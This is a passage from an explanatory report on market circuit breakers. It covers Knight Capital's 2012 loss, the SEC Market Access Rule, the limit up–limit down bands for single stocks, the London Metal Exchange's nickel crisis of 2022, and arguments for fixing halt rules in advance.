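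The SEC's order does not give the duration of each step, but Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis and on a repair that increased the rate of loss. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though staff could have disconnected SMARS without understanding Power Peg.

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages a little over $10 million a minute.

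| Total delay before the stop | Loss at the average rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 | A person noticing a danger and reacting |
| 15 seconds | $2.6 million | The longest limit state before a pause under today's single-stock rules |
| 1 minute | $10 million | CME staff halting futures by hand in March 2020 |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | A quick phone call to agree on a shutdown |
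| 15 minutes | $153 million | A short meeting |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | What happened |

These figures are rough. Popper (2012) reported the $10 million a minute the next day, based on an early figure of $440 million for Knight's loss from selling the stocks it had bought by mistake. The final loss therefore depended partly on how Knight sold the shares. The rate also probably rose once the fault had spread to the other servers, so an early stop might have saved more than the table shows.

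How fast a check had to be depends on the loss Knight could bear. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and it stayed in business. If $7.5 million was the limit, trading on 1 August had to stop within 44 seconds. An alert person with a kill switch and permission to use it might have managed that, though not reliably. If Knight could have borne $50 million, the deadline was nearly five minutes, which a well-drilled trading desk should be able to meet.

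Software could have done far better than either. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, roughly $2.5 million a second. If those positions reached the account at an even pace, they broke the limit within the first second. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of position, so a stop at $2 million would have limited the loss to about $140,000. A limit that low might have stopped trading on normal days too, since the account held leftovers from several sources, but even a $200 million limit would have cut the loss to about $14 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one of its trading groups.

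### Why halts based on prices left Knight trading

Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so its orders largely cancelled out in any index. The S&P 500 finished the day down 0.3 percent, according to Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. It would have had to fall much further to trigger a market-wide halt.

In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Price bands might have blocked some of those trades. The SEC had approved the bands two months before the trades, but they did not start until 8 April 2013, according to its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). Trial pauses for single stocks were in force, and Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings* reported at least six on the New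 York Stock Exchange, including one in China Cord Blood, which rose more than 150 percent, and one in CoreLogic, which fell more than 11 percent.

A trader on the exchange floor told Financial Advisor that officials slowed or stopped trading when they saw odd prices, and that they caught most cases quickly but not all, because so many came at once. The exchange reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six, Wizzard Software, reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Only trades at least 30 percent away from the opening price qualified for cancellation, so Knight had to keep most of what it had bought.

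Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said the pauses and the clearer rules on cancelling trades had helped to limit the impact, in a statement that appears in CMS's *SEC* (2012). That is fair for other investors, since a pause in CoreLogic kept people from trading it at a bad price. But the pause did not stop SMARS from sending orders in the other 153 stocks. Pausing all 154 would have protected Knight, but it would also have stopped everyone else from trading them because of a fault at one firm.

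### What the Market Access Rule requires

US law already had a rule for this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and it covers the orders they send, whatever happens to prices. According to the SEC, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
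- block orders that are wrong in price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must also document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. These pre-trade controls can bring the formula's loss close to zero, because they stop a bad order before it reaches the market. A total limit on capital is looser, because it lets orders through until they add up to a dangerous amount. Knight still needed such a limit, since most of its child orders would have looked normal individually.

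Knight had some controls that applied before orders reached SMARS. It had nothing that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those going in, and no firm-wide capital limit that could block an order. It capped order prices at 9.5 percent from the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders.

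Knight's compliance staff had nevertheless concluded that the firm met the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule requires him to certify, and he did not notice the error. After the test-data loss of October 2011, Knight had fixed the system involved but had not changed its wider controls.

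In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. The rule had been in force for a year before the accident, but it left each firm to build its own controls and judge whether they were good enough. An automatic check at Knight would have worked in under a second, but getting one built depended on compliance reviews and annual certificates, and that slower process had already failed before the accident.

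### Falls that end before a halt can begin

Some price moves, like the sudden jumps and drops that Johnson and colleagues collected, end before any of the halts described so far can take effect. The index used for the market-wide rule updates only once a second, and a single-stock pause can take 15 seconds to begin. Many of these moves are also too small to trigger either halt.

The formula needs a limit here, because such an event stops by itself. If the event would last T seconds, a check that takes D seconds prevents a loss equal to the rate of loss multiplied by T − D, and it prevents nothing if D is longer than T. The size of the price drop also limits the loss. An investor who sells $10,000 of stock at the bottom of a 1 percent drop loses about $100, even if the price was falling at 40 percent a second. Knight's loss was far slower by that measure but far more dangerous, because the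 fault would not have ended by itself. The speed of an event is therefore a poor guide to how urgently it needs a check unless one also knows how long it will last and how much money is exposed.

A check on moves this short has to examine each order or trade as it arrives. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes software the exchange now uses to do this. The software measures how far a price moves within a set time and, if the move is too large, can put the contract into a reserved state. In some cases it only cancels the rest of the order responsible, and the market stays open.

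## Single-stock bands: how limit up–limit down works

US stock exchanges also check each trade as it happens against the price bands of the limit up–limit down (LULD) plan. The plan covers nearly all US-listed stocks and funds between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m., and it can pause one stock while the others keep trading.

### How the band moves

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the current text of the plan. A central data processor calculates a stock's reference price by averaging the prices of its eligible trades over the last five minutes. The average is not weighted by trade size, so a trade of 100 shares counts as much as one of 10,000. The band extends a set percentage above and below the reference price.

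The processor updates the average continuously but changes the reference price only if the average has moved at least 1 percent from it and the current reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds. A reference price of $50 therefore stays in place until the average reaches $49.50 or $50.50. If nobody trades the stock for five minutes, the old reference price remains.

The first reference price of the day is normally the stock's opening price on its listing exchange. If the stock opens without a trade, the processor uses the previous day's close. Until July 2016 it instead used the midpoint between the bid and the ask, which can be far from a sensible price when few people are trading the stock. According to the SEC (2019), these poor reference prices caused pauses at the wrong levels, and the number of pauses dropped significantly after the change.

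The width of the band depends on the stock's tier, its price and the time of day. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies. It also contains the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (ETPs), which are mostly ETFs. Tier 2 contains everything else except rights and warrants, which have no bands.

| Previous day's close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | From 3:35 p.m. to the close |
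|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5 percent | 10 percent | Tier 1 doubles to 10 percent; tier 2 stays at 10 |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 percent | 20 percent | Both double to 40 percent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | The same | Both double |

The previous close determines which row applies for the whole day. A tier 2 stock that closed at $3.01 has a band of about 30 cents on either side the next morning, while one that closed at $3.00 has a band of 60 cents. Some funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily return of an index. The plan multiplies the tier 2 percentage for these funds by the same factor, so a fund that aims for three times the index's return has a 30 percent band if its price is above $3.

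### At the edge of the band

The plan requires every exchange and off-exchange trading venue to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades outside the band. The opening, reopening and closing auctions on the listing exchange are exempt because they must be able to set a new price.

A stock enters a limit state when the lowest asking price equals the bottom of the band or the highest bid equals the top. During a limit state, trading can continue only inside the band, and the processor stops moving the band. If traders fill or cancel every offer at the bottom within 15 seconds, the limit state ends. Otherwise, the listing exchange must declare a trading pause.

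The 15-second wait helps to separate accidents from real changes in value. If a clumsy order has pushed a $50 stock down to $47.50, other traders will see a bargain, buy the shares and end the limit state. If bad news has cut the stock's value to $40, nobody will want it at $47.50, and the price cannot fall to $40 while the band stays where it is. Trading then pauses, and an auction can set the lower price.

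### A sudden fall, second by second

In the thin order book of the invented $50 stock from the start of this report, an order to sell 800 shares got an average of $18.07 a share with no band in place. Now suppose the stock is in tier 1 with a reference price of $50, so its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50, and a burst of selling again brings orders to sell a total of 800 shares.

| Time | What happens |
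|---|---|
| 11:00:10 | The sellers get $49.99 for 100 shares and $49.50 for another 100. The next bid, at $45.00, is outside the band, so the exchange offers the other 600 shares at $47.50. The limit state begins. |
| 11:00:16 | A buyer takes 200 shares at $47.50, leaving 400. |
| 11:00:25 | Fifteen seconds are up and 400 shares are still on offer. The listing exchange declares a pause, and trading stops everywhere. |
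| 11:05:25 | The reopening auction matches the waiting orders at $49.20, and trading resumes. |

The auction price becomes the new reference price, which gives a band from $46.74 to $51.66. The sellers receive an average of $48.91 across their 800 shares. Much of that improvement depends on the assumption that buyers turned up during the pause. Without them, the band would still have prevented sales at one cent, but the shares might not have sold at $49.20.

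Whether a limit state begins also depends on how the exchange handles the leftover 600 shares. Cboe, which runs several US stock exchanges, explains in its *Limit Up/Down FAQ* that its software normally moves an ordinary limit order to the edge of the band and leaves it there, but cancels the unfilled part of most market orders. If the exchange had cancelled all 600 shares, no limit state would have begun, because the best bid would have been $45.00, below the band, and the lowest offer would still have been $50.01, inside it.

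A stock is in a straddle state when the best price on one side of the market lies outside the band but the stock is not in a limit state. If that price is the best bid, nobody can sell at it, yet no 15-second clock is running. The listing exchange may declare a pause under its own procedures if trading looks abnormal enough. A stock with no executable bids can therefore stay open until the exchange chooses to pause it or new orders arrive.

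### Reopening

The reopening auction also has price limits. After a fall, according to Cboe, the lowest acceptable price starts 5 percent below the edge of the band that led to the pause, or about $45.13 in the example. If the orders do not match at an acceptable price after five minutes, the exchange lowers the limit by the same amount, to $42.75, and extends the auction by another five minutes. It can do this repeatedly. After the second extension, the stock may reopen as soon as the orders match inside the range.

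As after a market-wide halt, other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock before they resume trading. They also need a new band from the processor. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening, the others may resume trading without it, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. In that case, the band is three times its normal width for the first 30 seconds. A stock still paused in the last ten minutes of the day does not reopen before the close, and its listing exchange tries to set a closing price in an auction at 4:00.

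Cboe rejects market orders for a stock's options while the stock is in a limit state or a straddle state. When the stock pauses, Cboe cancels all open orders for its options and accepts new ones only after trading resumes.

### A slow fall without a pause

A steady fall can do far more damage than the burst of selling without reaching the edge of the band. Suppose the same stock has been trading quietly at $50, then starts to fall 1 percent a minute, with one trade every second.

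| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Reference price | Bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $47.50 |
| 5 | $47.55 | $49.00 | $46.55 |
| 10 | $45.22 | $46.59 | $44.26 |
| 20 | $40.90 | $42.14 | $40.03 |
| 30 | $36.99 | $38.11 | $36.20 |

A tier 1 stock that falls steadily by 1 percent a minute loses 26 percent in half an hour, and trading never pauses. The five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, so it stays about 2.5 percent above the current price. The reference price can be up to 1 percent higher still, because it does not change until the average has moved that far. After the first few minutes it changes once a minute, so the 30-second minimum between changes makes no difference. The stock's price is therefore at most about 3.5 percent below the reference price, and it would have to be 5 percent below to reach the lower band.

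By the same arithmetic, a tier 1 stock could fall 1.5 percent a minute and lose 36 percent in half an hour without a pause. At 2 percent a minute, it would reach the edge of its band after about three minutes. A tier 2 stock has a wider band, so it could fall 3 percent a minute and lose 60 percent in half an hour without a pause.

Real prices move less smoothly than this. A stock sliding by 1 percent a minute would reach the edge of its band if it suddenly dropped by a further 1.6 to 2.6 percent, depending on how recently the reference price had changed. A real fall of 26 percent in half an hour would probably include at least one such drop. Still, the example shows that LULD limits how quickly a price can move, but not how far.

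That fits the plan's purpose of dealing with large moves over a short time. Half an hour is also long enough for people to look for the cause and for exchange staff to consider a halt. But if nobody steps in, the rule won't prevent any of the loss.

### Rolling and fixed references

The market-wide circuit breaker has the opposite strengths and weaknesses because it measures every fall from the previous day's close. If the sliding stock had closed at $50 the day before, a similar rule with a 7 percent trigger would halt trading at $46.50, a little over seven minutes into the fall.

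The fixed reference does worse when a price has risen first. Suppose a stock closes at $50, climbs to $56 by noon the next day and then drops to $47 within a second. It has fallen 16 percent, but it is only 6 percent below the previous close, so a 7 percent trigger would not halt trading. Under LULD, the bottom of its band at noon would be about $53.20, and the exchange would block any trade below that.

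The two rules also treat overnight losses differently. If a stock closes at $50 and opens at $35 the next morning, its reference price starts the day at $35, so the 30 percent loss does not count under LULD. The market-wide rule counts overnight losses in full, which is why it halted trading one second after the opening on 16 March 2020.

Neither rule will stop trading in a company whose share price slides slowly while the rest of the market holds steady. If most of the market slides slowly, the S&P 500 will eventually reach its 7 percent trigger.

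### From emergency pauses to a permanent plan

The single-stock pauses of June 2010 stopped trading after a sharp move, but they had no price band to block the bad trades themselves. The exchanges filed the limit up–limit down (LULD) plan with the SEC on 5 April 2011 to replace the pauses. The SEC approved the plan in May 2012, and it began as a trial on 8 April 2013.

The trial lasted six years. The SEC extended it six times, and by the end the plan had gone through 14 amendments. The two most important took effect in November 2017, in response to the disorderly trading of 24 August 2015. They made other exchanges wait for the listing exchange's auction and introduced the widening price limits.

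On 11 April 2019 the SEC made the plan permanent. It cited evidence that exchanges had to cancel six or more trades in one stock on the same day less often than under the 2010 pauses or before them. However, one study found more pauses and more cancelled trades in tier 2 stocks under LULD. The SEC suggested that the poor opening reference prices could explain this result, since the study covered only the period before the 2016 correction. That is plausible, but the SEC did not show that those prices accounted for the whole increase.

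The same order narrowed the bands at the start of the day. They had been twice as wide between 9:30 and 9:45, to allow for volatile early trading, and had then shrunk to normal width all at once. This caused some pauses by itself, because some stocks that had been well inside the wide band were suddenly at or beyond the edge of the narrow one. An industry group noted that over 21 percent of limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after 9:45.

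The exchanges' analysis of past trading suggested that removing the wider band could quadruple limit states and pauses at the opening for stocks and triple them for ETPs. The analysis could not account for traders changing their behaviour, and the exchanges expected them to adapt by keeping their orders inside the narrower band. The SEC accepted this and asked the exchanges to report later on whether traders had adapted. The SEC also ended the doubling of the band before the close for tier 2 stocks above $3. Cboe gives 24 February 2020 as the expected date for both changes, two weeks before the first market-wide halt of that March.

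The right width is still in dispute. In October 2023 the exchanges asked to move almost all ETPs into tier 1, which would have halved the bands of many thinly traded funds. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) reports the exchanges' estimate that, in the period they studied, narrower bands would have blocked trades worth at least $36.8 million and perhaps as much as $711.1 million. The exchanges also found that more than 60 percent of the time, the price had moved back towards its earlier level five and ten minutes after such a trade, which suggests that a brief shortage of orders caused many of the bad prices.

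Large fund managers supported the change, while some individual investors objected that narrower bands would interfere with price discovery. The SEC rejected the exchanges' application in September 2024, almost 11 months after they filed it, saying they had not shown that the change met the legal standard. Narrowing a band prevents some trades at bad prices but can also stop a price from moving when it should.

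### Limit states and pauses in an ordinary year

Market-wide halts are rare, but single-stock pauses happen every day. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchange representatives who run the plan, counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 389 and 43 per trading day. Limit states rose 29 percent from 75,217 in 2024, and pauses rose 22 percent from 8,787.

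About one limit state in nine became a pause in 2025. Earlier studies cited by the SEC in 2019 found that over 90 percent of limit states ended in less than five seconds. If that still holds, most of those that last longer become pauses. So in the great majority of cases, traders clear the orders at the edge of the band and no pause is needed.

The daily averages for 2025 differ greatly between groups. The table leaves out a few small groups with hardly any events.

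| Group | Securities | Limit states per day | Pauses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 stocks, $3 and above | 1,013 | 20.8 | 0.4 |
| Tier 1 ETPs, $3 and above | 1,308 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Tier 2 stocks, $3 and above | 4,434 | 251.2 | 30.6 |
| Tier 2 stocks, $0.75 to $3 | 984 | 39.4 | 3.3 to 6.6 |
| Tier 2 stocks, below $0.75 | 268 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Tier 2 ETPs without leverage, $3 and above | 2,471 | 8.2 | 1.4 |

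The fourth row gives a range because the annual report appears to contain an error. Its breakdown lists 6.6 pauses a day for that group, but 3.3 would match the report's overall total. With either figure, tier 2 stocks at $3 and above had at least 65 percent of all pauses while making up 41 percent of securities.

At these rates, a large-company stock in tier 1 would pause on average about once every ten years. A tier 2 stock would pause about once every seven months if priced at $3 or above, and about once every eight weeks if priced below 75 cents. But a few volatile stocks can pause several times in a day. Large companies' stocks pause less often, even though their bands are half as wide, mainly because they are more liquid and their prices jump less.

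The first 15 minutes of the trading day had 1,823 pauses in 2025, about 17 percent of the year's total. Pauses were five times as frequent per minute then as in the middle of the day. The last 25 minutes had only 363.

Straddle states are far more common than limit states or pauses, with more than a million in 2025. The LULD Operating Committee considers them much less important, because they mostly reflect wide gaps between bids and offers in stocks that few people are trading. But a 2017 analysis for the SEC found more than 140 a day that lasted over five minutes. In these cases the exchange has to decide whether to pause the stock, and its staff could not examine each of the thousands of straddle states a day.

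## Why the rule is fixed before the emergency

One reason to leave halts to a rule is that exchange staff cannot examine thousands of cases a day. Another is that, even with enough time, people may decide badly in an emergency or remove a safeguard that is working. A rule protects against this only if the people on duty cannot override it.

A halt is automatic if it starts without anyone having to decide at the time. It is a pre-commitment if people chose the response beforehand and nobody can change it during the emergency. The US market-wide circuit breaker is both, which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

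The London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, had automatic price bands but was not committed to keeping them. Software rejected any order outside the bands, but staff could widen them or switch them off, and in March 2022 they did both. An exchange could instead commit itself to halting a company's shares whenever it concludes that the company's accounts are false. That halt would not be automatic, because somebody would have to judge the accounts, but it would be mandatory once the exchange had found them false. The LME had a weaker commitment of this kind. Staff who saw a situation that might warrant a halt had to report it to a manager at once, but the manager could keep the market open.

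### The halts nobody planned

The case for planning halts in advance goes back to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady led after the 1987 crash. It argued that the crash had produced its own unplanned circuit breakers: an overloaded order system, improvised halts, jammed telephone lines and some market makers who stopped responding. A market can absorb only so much one-sided selling, so trading will stop somewhere if the fall is violent enough. Exchanges can design that stop beforehand or leave it to "chaos and system failure".

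Unplanned stops do extra damage because they affect one part of the market and not the rest. By the afternoon of 19 October 1987, arbitrageurs could no longer use the New York Stock Exchange's order system to sell stocks while they bought index futures. This hampered computerised selling, which may have looked helpful for stocks, but it also deprived the futures market of those buyers. Futures fell well below the value of the stocks, and the gap put more pressure on stock prices.

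A planned halt can also change what traders do well before a crash. In 1987 many large funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that aimed to cap losses by selling more and more index futures as the market fell. On 19 October three such sellers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The strategy relied on there always being buyers. If the rules require trading to stop in a steep fall, a fund can see that it will not be able to sell everything in an afternoon, and it may choose a different strategy. This works only if the fund believes the exchange will actually halt trading.

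The argument supports a percentage trigger less than it may seem, because a designed halt replaces an accidental one only if it comes first, and a fall in price is a rough guide to whether systems are about to fail. In October 1997 a fall in prices halted trading, although SEC staff later found little sign of a liquidity shortage. The Chicago Fed suggested a trigger based on the share of stocks that had stopped trading, a measure the Chicago options exchange had used in 1987. That trigger would measure the strain more directly, but it would act only after part of the market had failed.

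### Why officials might not keep a promise

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general case for binding officials in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to build houses. It could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once the houses exist, building the defences is sensible. People foresee this, so they build. The government makes a reasonable choice at each step and ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

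An exchange can face the same problem. It wants its members to keep their positions small enough to survive a sharp move in prices, so it promises that all trades will stand. When the move comes and several members face ruin, cancelling trades may be the least bad option. Members who expect this have less reason to limit their positions. The Presidential Task Force proposed putting one agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, in charge of coordinating the markets, but worried that traders might similarly take more risk because they expected the Federal Reserve to rescue them.

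The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their bargaining position by giving up a choice. If exchange employees cannot lift a halt, traders gain nothing by phoning to demand that they do so.

Both arguments depend on what other people expect. A simpler argument is that officials in a crisis are short of information and under pressure, so they may choose badly even if nobody has tried to predict their decisions. The LME's nickel crisis is a good test of this because the exchange left the main decisions to people.

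### Nickel in March 2022

The LME's main nickel contract is a future for delivery in three months. Some firms held large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. These firms have to pay margin, a deposit against their losses, and a firm that cannot pay may have to buy nickel to close its position. Its buying raises the price and the losses of everyone else who is short, which traders call a short squeeze.

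The price of nickel began to climb after Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine. The timeline below, in London time, comes mostly from the *Final Notice* (2025), in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, set out its case against the exchange.

| Time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | $29,770 | Trading opens |
| About 1:47 a.m. | Rising | Staff start widening the hourly price band |
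| 7:16 a.m. | $37,000 | Nickel is up almost 28 percent from Friday's close |
| About 4:00 p.m. | About $48,000 | A committee meets and decides against a price limit |
| 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes |
| Tuesday 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff switch off the price bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | The rise speeds up |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 7:30 a.m. | Just above $80,000 | Senior managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
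| 8:15 a.m. | No trading | The suspension begins |
| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The LME announces that it is cancelling Tuesday's trades |

The LME used one price band to limit the gap between consecutive trades and another to limit how far the price could move in an hour. The hourly band had never constrained trading in any metal before that Monday. When nickel hit it, staff in Hong Kong, who ran the market overnight, widened it in four steps from $2,350 to $6,000.

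Senior people had plenty of warning. At 7:45 a.m. on Monday a manager wrote that the price could get out of control unless the exchange acted. The Shanghai Futures Exchange had already halted its own nickel contract after a 12 percent rise, and some LME members asked for a similar limit. The committee that met at 4:00 p.m. worried that a limit would block a genuine change in price, might have unintended consequences and would be hard to introduce. Most of its members also expected the price to fall when the market reopened. The committee asked for more work on the idea.

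Nobody told the Hong Kong team, usually two people, about the committee's concerns. That night traders telephoned and e-mailed to complain that the system was rejecting their orders. The team believed its job was to let genuine trades through, so at 4:49 a.m. it switched off both bands. It e-mailed this to managers who were not at work. It had their telephone numbers but no instruction to ring if the price kept rising.

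A board member woke at about 5:30 a.m. and saw the price on his phone. Senior managers started discussing the problem 78 minutes after 4:49 a.m., took another 83 minutes to decide on a suspension and another 45 to carry it out. The price rose by more than $31,000 in 24 of those minutes.

Human slowness explains the events of Tuesday much better than those of Monday. The committee met more than 14 hours after nickel first hit its band, so it had time to think, but it made the wrong forecast. It also did not know the largest cause of the rise, which was the link between the LME's market and big private contracts that the exchange could not see. The managers who suspended trading on Tuesday did not know that their price bands were off until around the following day.

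### What a firmer rule would have changed

The LME had an automatic safeguard, its price bands, but the people on duty switched it off. At $6,000 an hour, the price would have taken nearly seven hours to rise as far as it did in the next 79 minutes. The case is therefore stronger evidence for committing to a rule in advance than for automating it.

But keeping to the original hourly band would not have prevented Monday's rise. A limit of $2,350 an hour allows a move of about $42,000 over an 18-hour trading day, and nickel rose by about half that. Like the US single-stock bands, the hourly band restrained sudden moves but allowed a sustained one.

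By the time nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022, the LME had introduced daily price limits on all its base metals. The limit for nickel was 15 percent from the previous day's closing price, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025). If the same limit had applied a week earlier, the price could not have passed about $33,300 on Monday or $38,200 on Tuesday.

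Such a limit would have held down the exchange's price and the margin calls based on it, but it might not have ended the squeeze. Shanghai's contract hit a limit on Monday and again on Tuesday, after rising another 15 percent, so the first halt had not exhausted the demand. According to Clifford Chance, the LME has stressed that the FCA did not find that the price bands could have prevented the disorder.

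### The cancelled trades

At Tuesday morning's prices, LME members would have owed $19.7 billion in margin on nickel, and several would probably have defaulted. The exchange cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight and calculated margin from Monday's closing price. The cancelled trades were worth $13.4 billion according to the FCA, or about $12 billion according to the High Court.

The cancellation rescued firms that were short at the expense of those that had sold to them at high prices. Two trading firms sued, with Elliott saying it had lost about $456 million in profits and Jane Street about $15 million, according to the judgment in *Elliott Associates LP & Ors v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (Swift and Bright, 2023). The exchange relied on a rule that let it cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate, and everyone who traded there had to accept its rules.

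The High Court ruled for the LME on all grounds in November 2023, the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, according to LME's *Judicial review*. The Court of Appeal accepted that letting the trades stand would have risked a "death spiral" in the metals market, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

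A lawful decision, even one that was right on the day, can still create the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Elliott complained that traders could no longer be certain of a trade before it settled (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). A squeeze eases when somebody is willing to sell at the high price. Firms that remember 2022 have less reason to sell next time, because the exchange may take back their profit. The size of this effect is hard to know, but fear of cancelled trades was one of the reasons firms gave for leaving the market during the Flash Crash.

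In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million. According to the FCA's announcement, this was its first enforcement action against a recognised investment exchange. The fine was for poor controls, not for cancelling trades. The LME had not trained its staff to treat an extreme price move as a danger in itself, and it had no written policy on when staff could switch off the bands.

### What a rule cannot judge

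The committee's reluctance to impose a limit was understandable, because a price trigger responds in the same way to a panic and to news that has changed what something is worth. In the second case, a halt only delays the new price and traps people who need to trade. Gould (1988), testifying to Congress after the 1987 crash, said that markets must be free to move to new price levels, and that narrow limits causing frequent shutdowns would defeat their own purpose.

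People can sometimes tell why a price is moving. On Monday evening an LME board member noticed that aluminium had fallen 3 percent while nickel had risen 66 percent, although Russia is a large producer of both. A manager replied that fear of sanctions explained the first 10 to 15 percent of nickel's rise and that traders closing short positions explained the rest. No price trigger at the LME could have made that comparison. But they exchanged these e-mails after the committee had made its decision, and the LME did not change course.

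Rule-makers also cannot foresee every emergency. On Monday the committee adopted a measure modelled on an earlier one for copper. It capped the extra price of metal for delivery within days, in case warehouses ran short. But in nickel that week the three-month contract was soaring, and the cap did nothing to stop it. A rule that applied the copper measure automatically would have taken effect sooner but been no more useful.

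European law provides for both rules and judgement. Swift and Bright quote a directive that requires exchanges to have "transparent and non-discretionary rules" for orderly trading and to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases. One way to combine the two is to let a rule start a short halt and leave any longer one to people. US markets mostly work like this. The 7 and 13 percent triggers stop trading for 15 minutes, so a mistaken halt does little harm, while officials must decide whether to close the markets for several days.

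### Who can switch the rule off

A rule set in advance is a firm commitment only if the power to change it is limited. At the LME, two junior employees could suspend the price bands in the middle of the night. Staff had been suspending them in volatile markets since at least March 2021, and an internal report that October warned that the practice exposed the market to mistaken orders. That same year, the exchange assured outside reviewers that its hourly band would hold back large price moves, so senior managers evidently still believed in the safeguard.

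The LME had also never told traders that the hourly band existed. A secret limit can block an order, but it cannot provide the benefit the Presidential Task Force had hoped for, which was that traders would take smaller risks beforehand.

The US market-wide rule is much harder to change. Exchanges share common rules and need the SEC's approval to amend them, so an employee cannot raise the 7 percent trigger to 9 percent when the index has nearly fallen that far. The industry reconsidered the rule in 2020 and kept the triggers unchanged. According to the MWCB Working Group, this took ten meetings over several months, with about 45 people at each.

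Even this commitment has a limit, because Section 12(k) also lets the SEC briefly suspend or alter exchange rules in an emergency. The rule therefore binds exchanges and traders more tightly than it binds the regulator. A regulator can also abandon a rule, as China's did in January 2016, four days after its market-wide halt took effect.

Making a rule hard to change also preserves its mistakes, as happened when the 1988 triggers drifted. One remedy is to forbid changes during the trading day and require a review at set intervals. Another is to write the adjustment into the rule, as the exchanges did when they replaced points with percentages. The triggers then adjust to the market without giving anyone the power to move them in a crisis.

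## What a pause achieves

A firm commitment to halt trading is only useful if the halt itself helps. That depends on how traders use the time and how the market behaves once it reopens. Calm during a halt is not evidence that it worked, because prices cannot fall while nobody can trade.

### The theory behind stopping

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, trace crashes partly to the kinds of orders traders have to use. Suppose an investor thinks a stock is worth $48 and sees it fall past $45. A market order to buy might be filled at $45, or at $49 if other buyers arrive first. A limit order at $46 caps the price, but it may be filled only because bad news has cut the stock's value to $40 and a faster trader sold before the investor could cancel. With either order, the investor has to commit without knowing what other traders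 know or are about to do.

On an ordinary day this risk is small. But a very large volume of selling can deter the buyers who would have stopped the fall, and the price can end up far from the one that fully informed traders would have reached. Greenwald and Stein conclude that a well-designed halt may help. During a halt, traders can revise their waiting orders as they learn more, and the reopening auction gives everyone the same price. Investors also have time to read the news, find cash and get approval for a large purchase.

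On this view, an automatic halt gives people time to deliberate. The software only has to stop trading quickly, and recovery depends on people using that time.

Other economists doubted that the time would help. Hautsch and Horvath (2017) summarise the dispute in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*. Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that a halt only postpones volatility, because sellers still want to sell when it ends. Lawrence Harris argued in 1998 that a pause can help when uninformed selling has pushed a price too low, but not when the company really is worth less.

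### Why before and after is not enough

Testing these ideas is hard because halts begin when markets are most volatile. Volatility will often drop after a halt even if the halt did nothing, just as somebody who takes a pill when a headache peaks will usually feel better an hour later whether or not the pill works.

Comparing stocks that paused with stocks that did not creates the opposite problem. The paused stocks will look more volatile afterwards, because whatever triggered the pause is still moving their prices. A fair test needs an estimate of what would have happened to the same stocks without a pause, and the studies differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

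### October 1997: half an hour that few traders used

The first market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, gave buyers 30 minutes to come forward. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) reconstructs the order books of 100 New York Stock Exchange stocks from electronic records of every order placed, filled or cancelled, and compares them with those from two ordinary periods that July and September.

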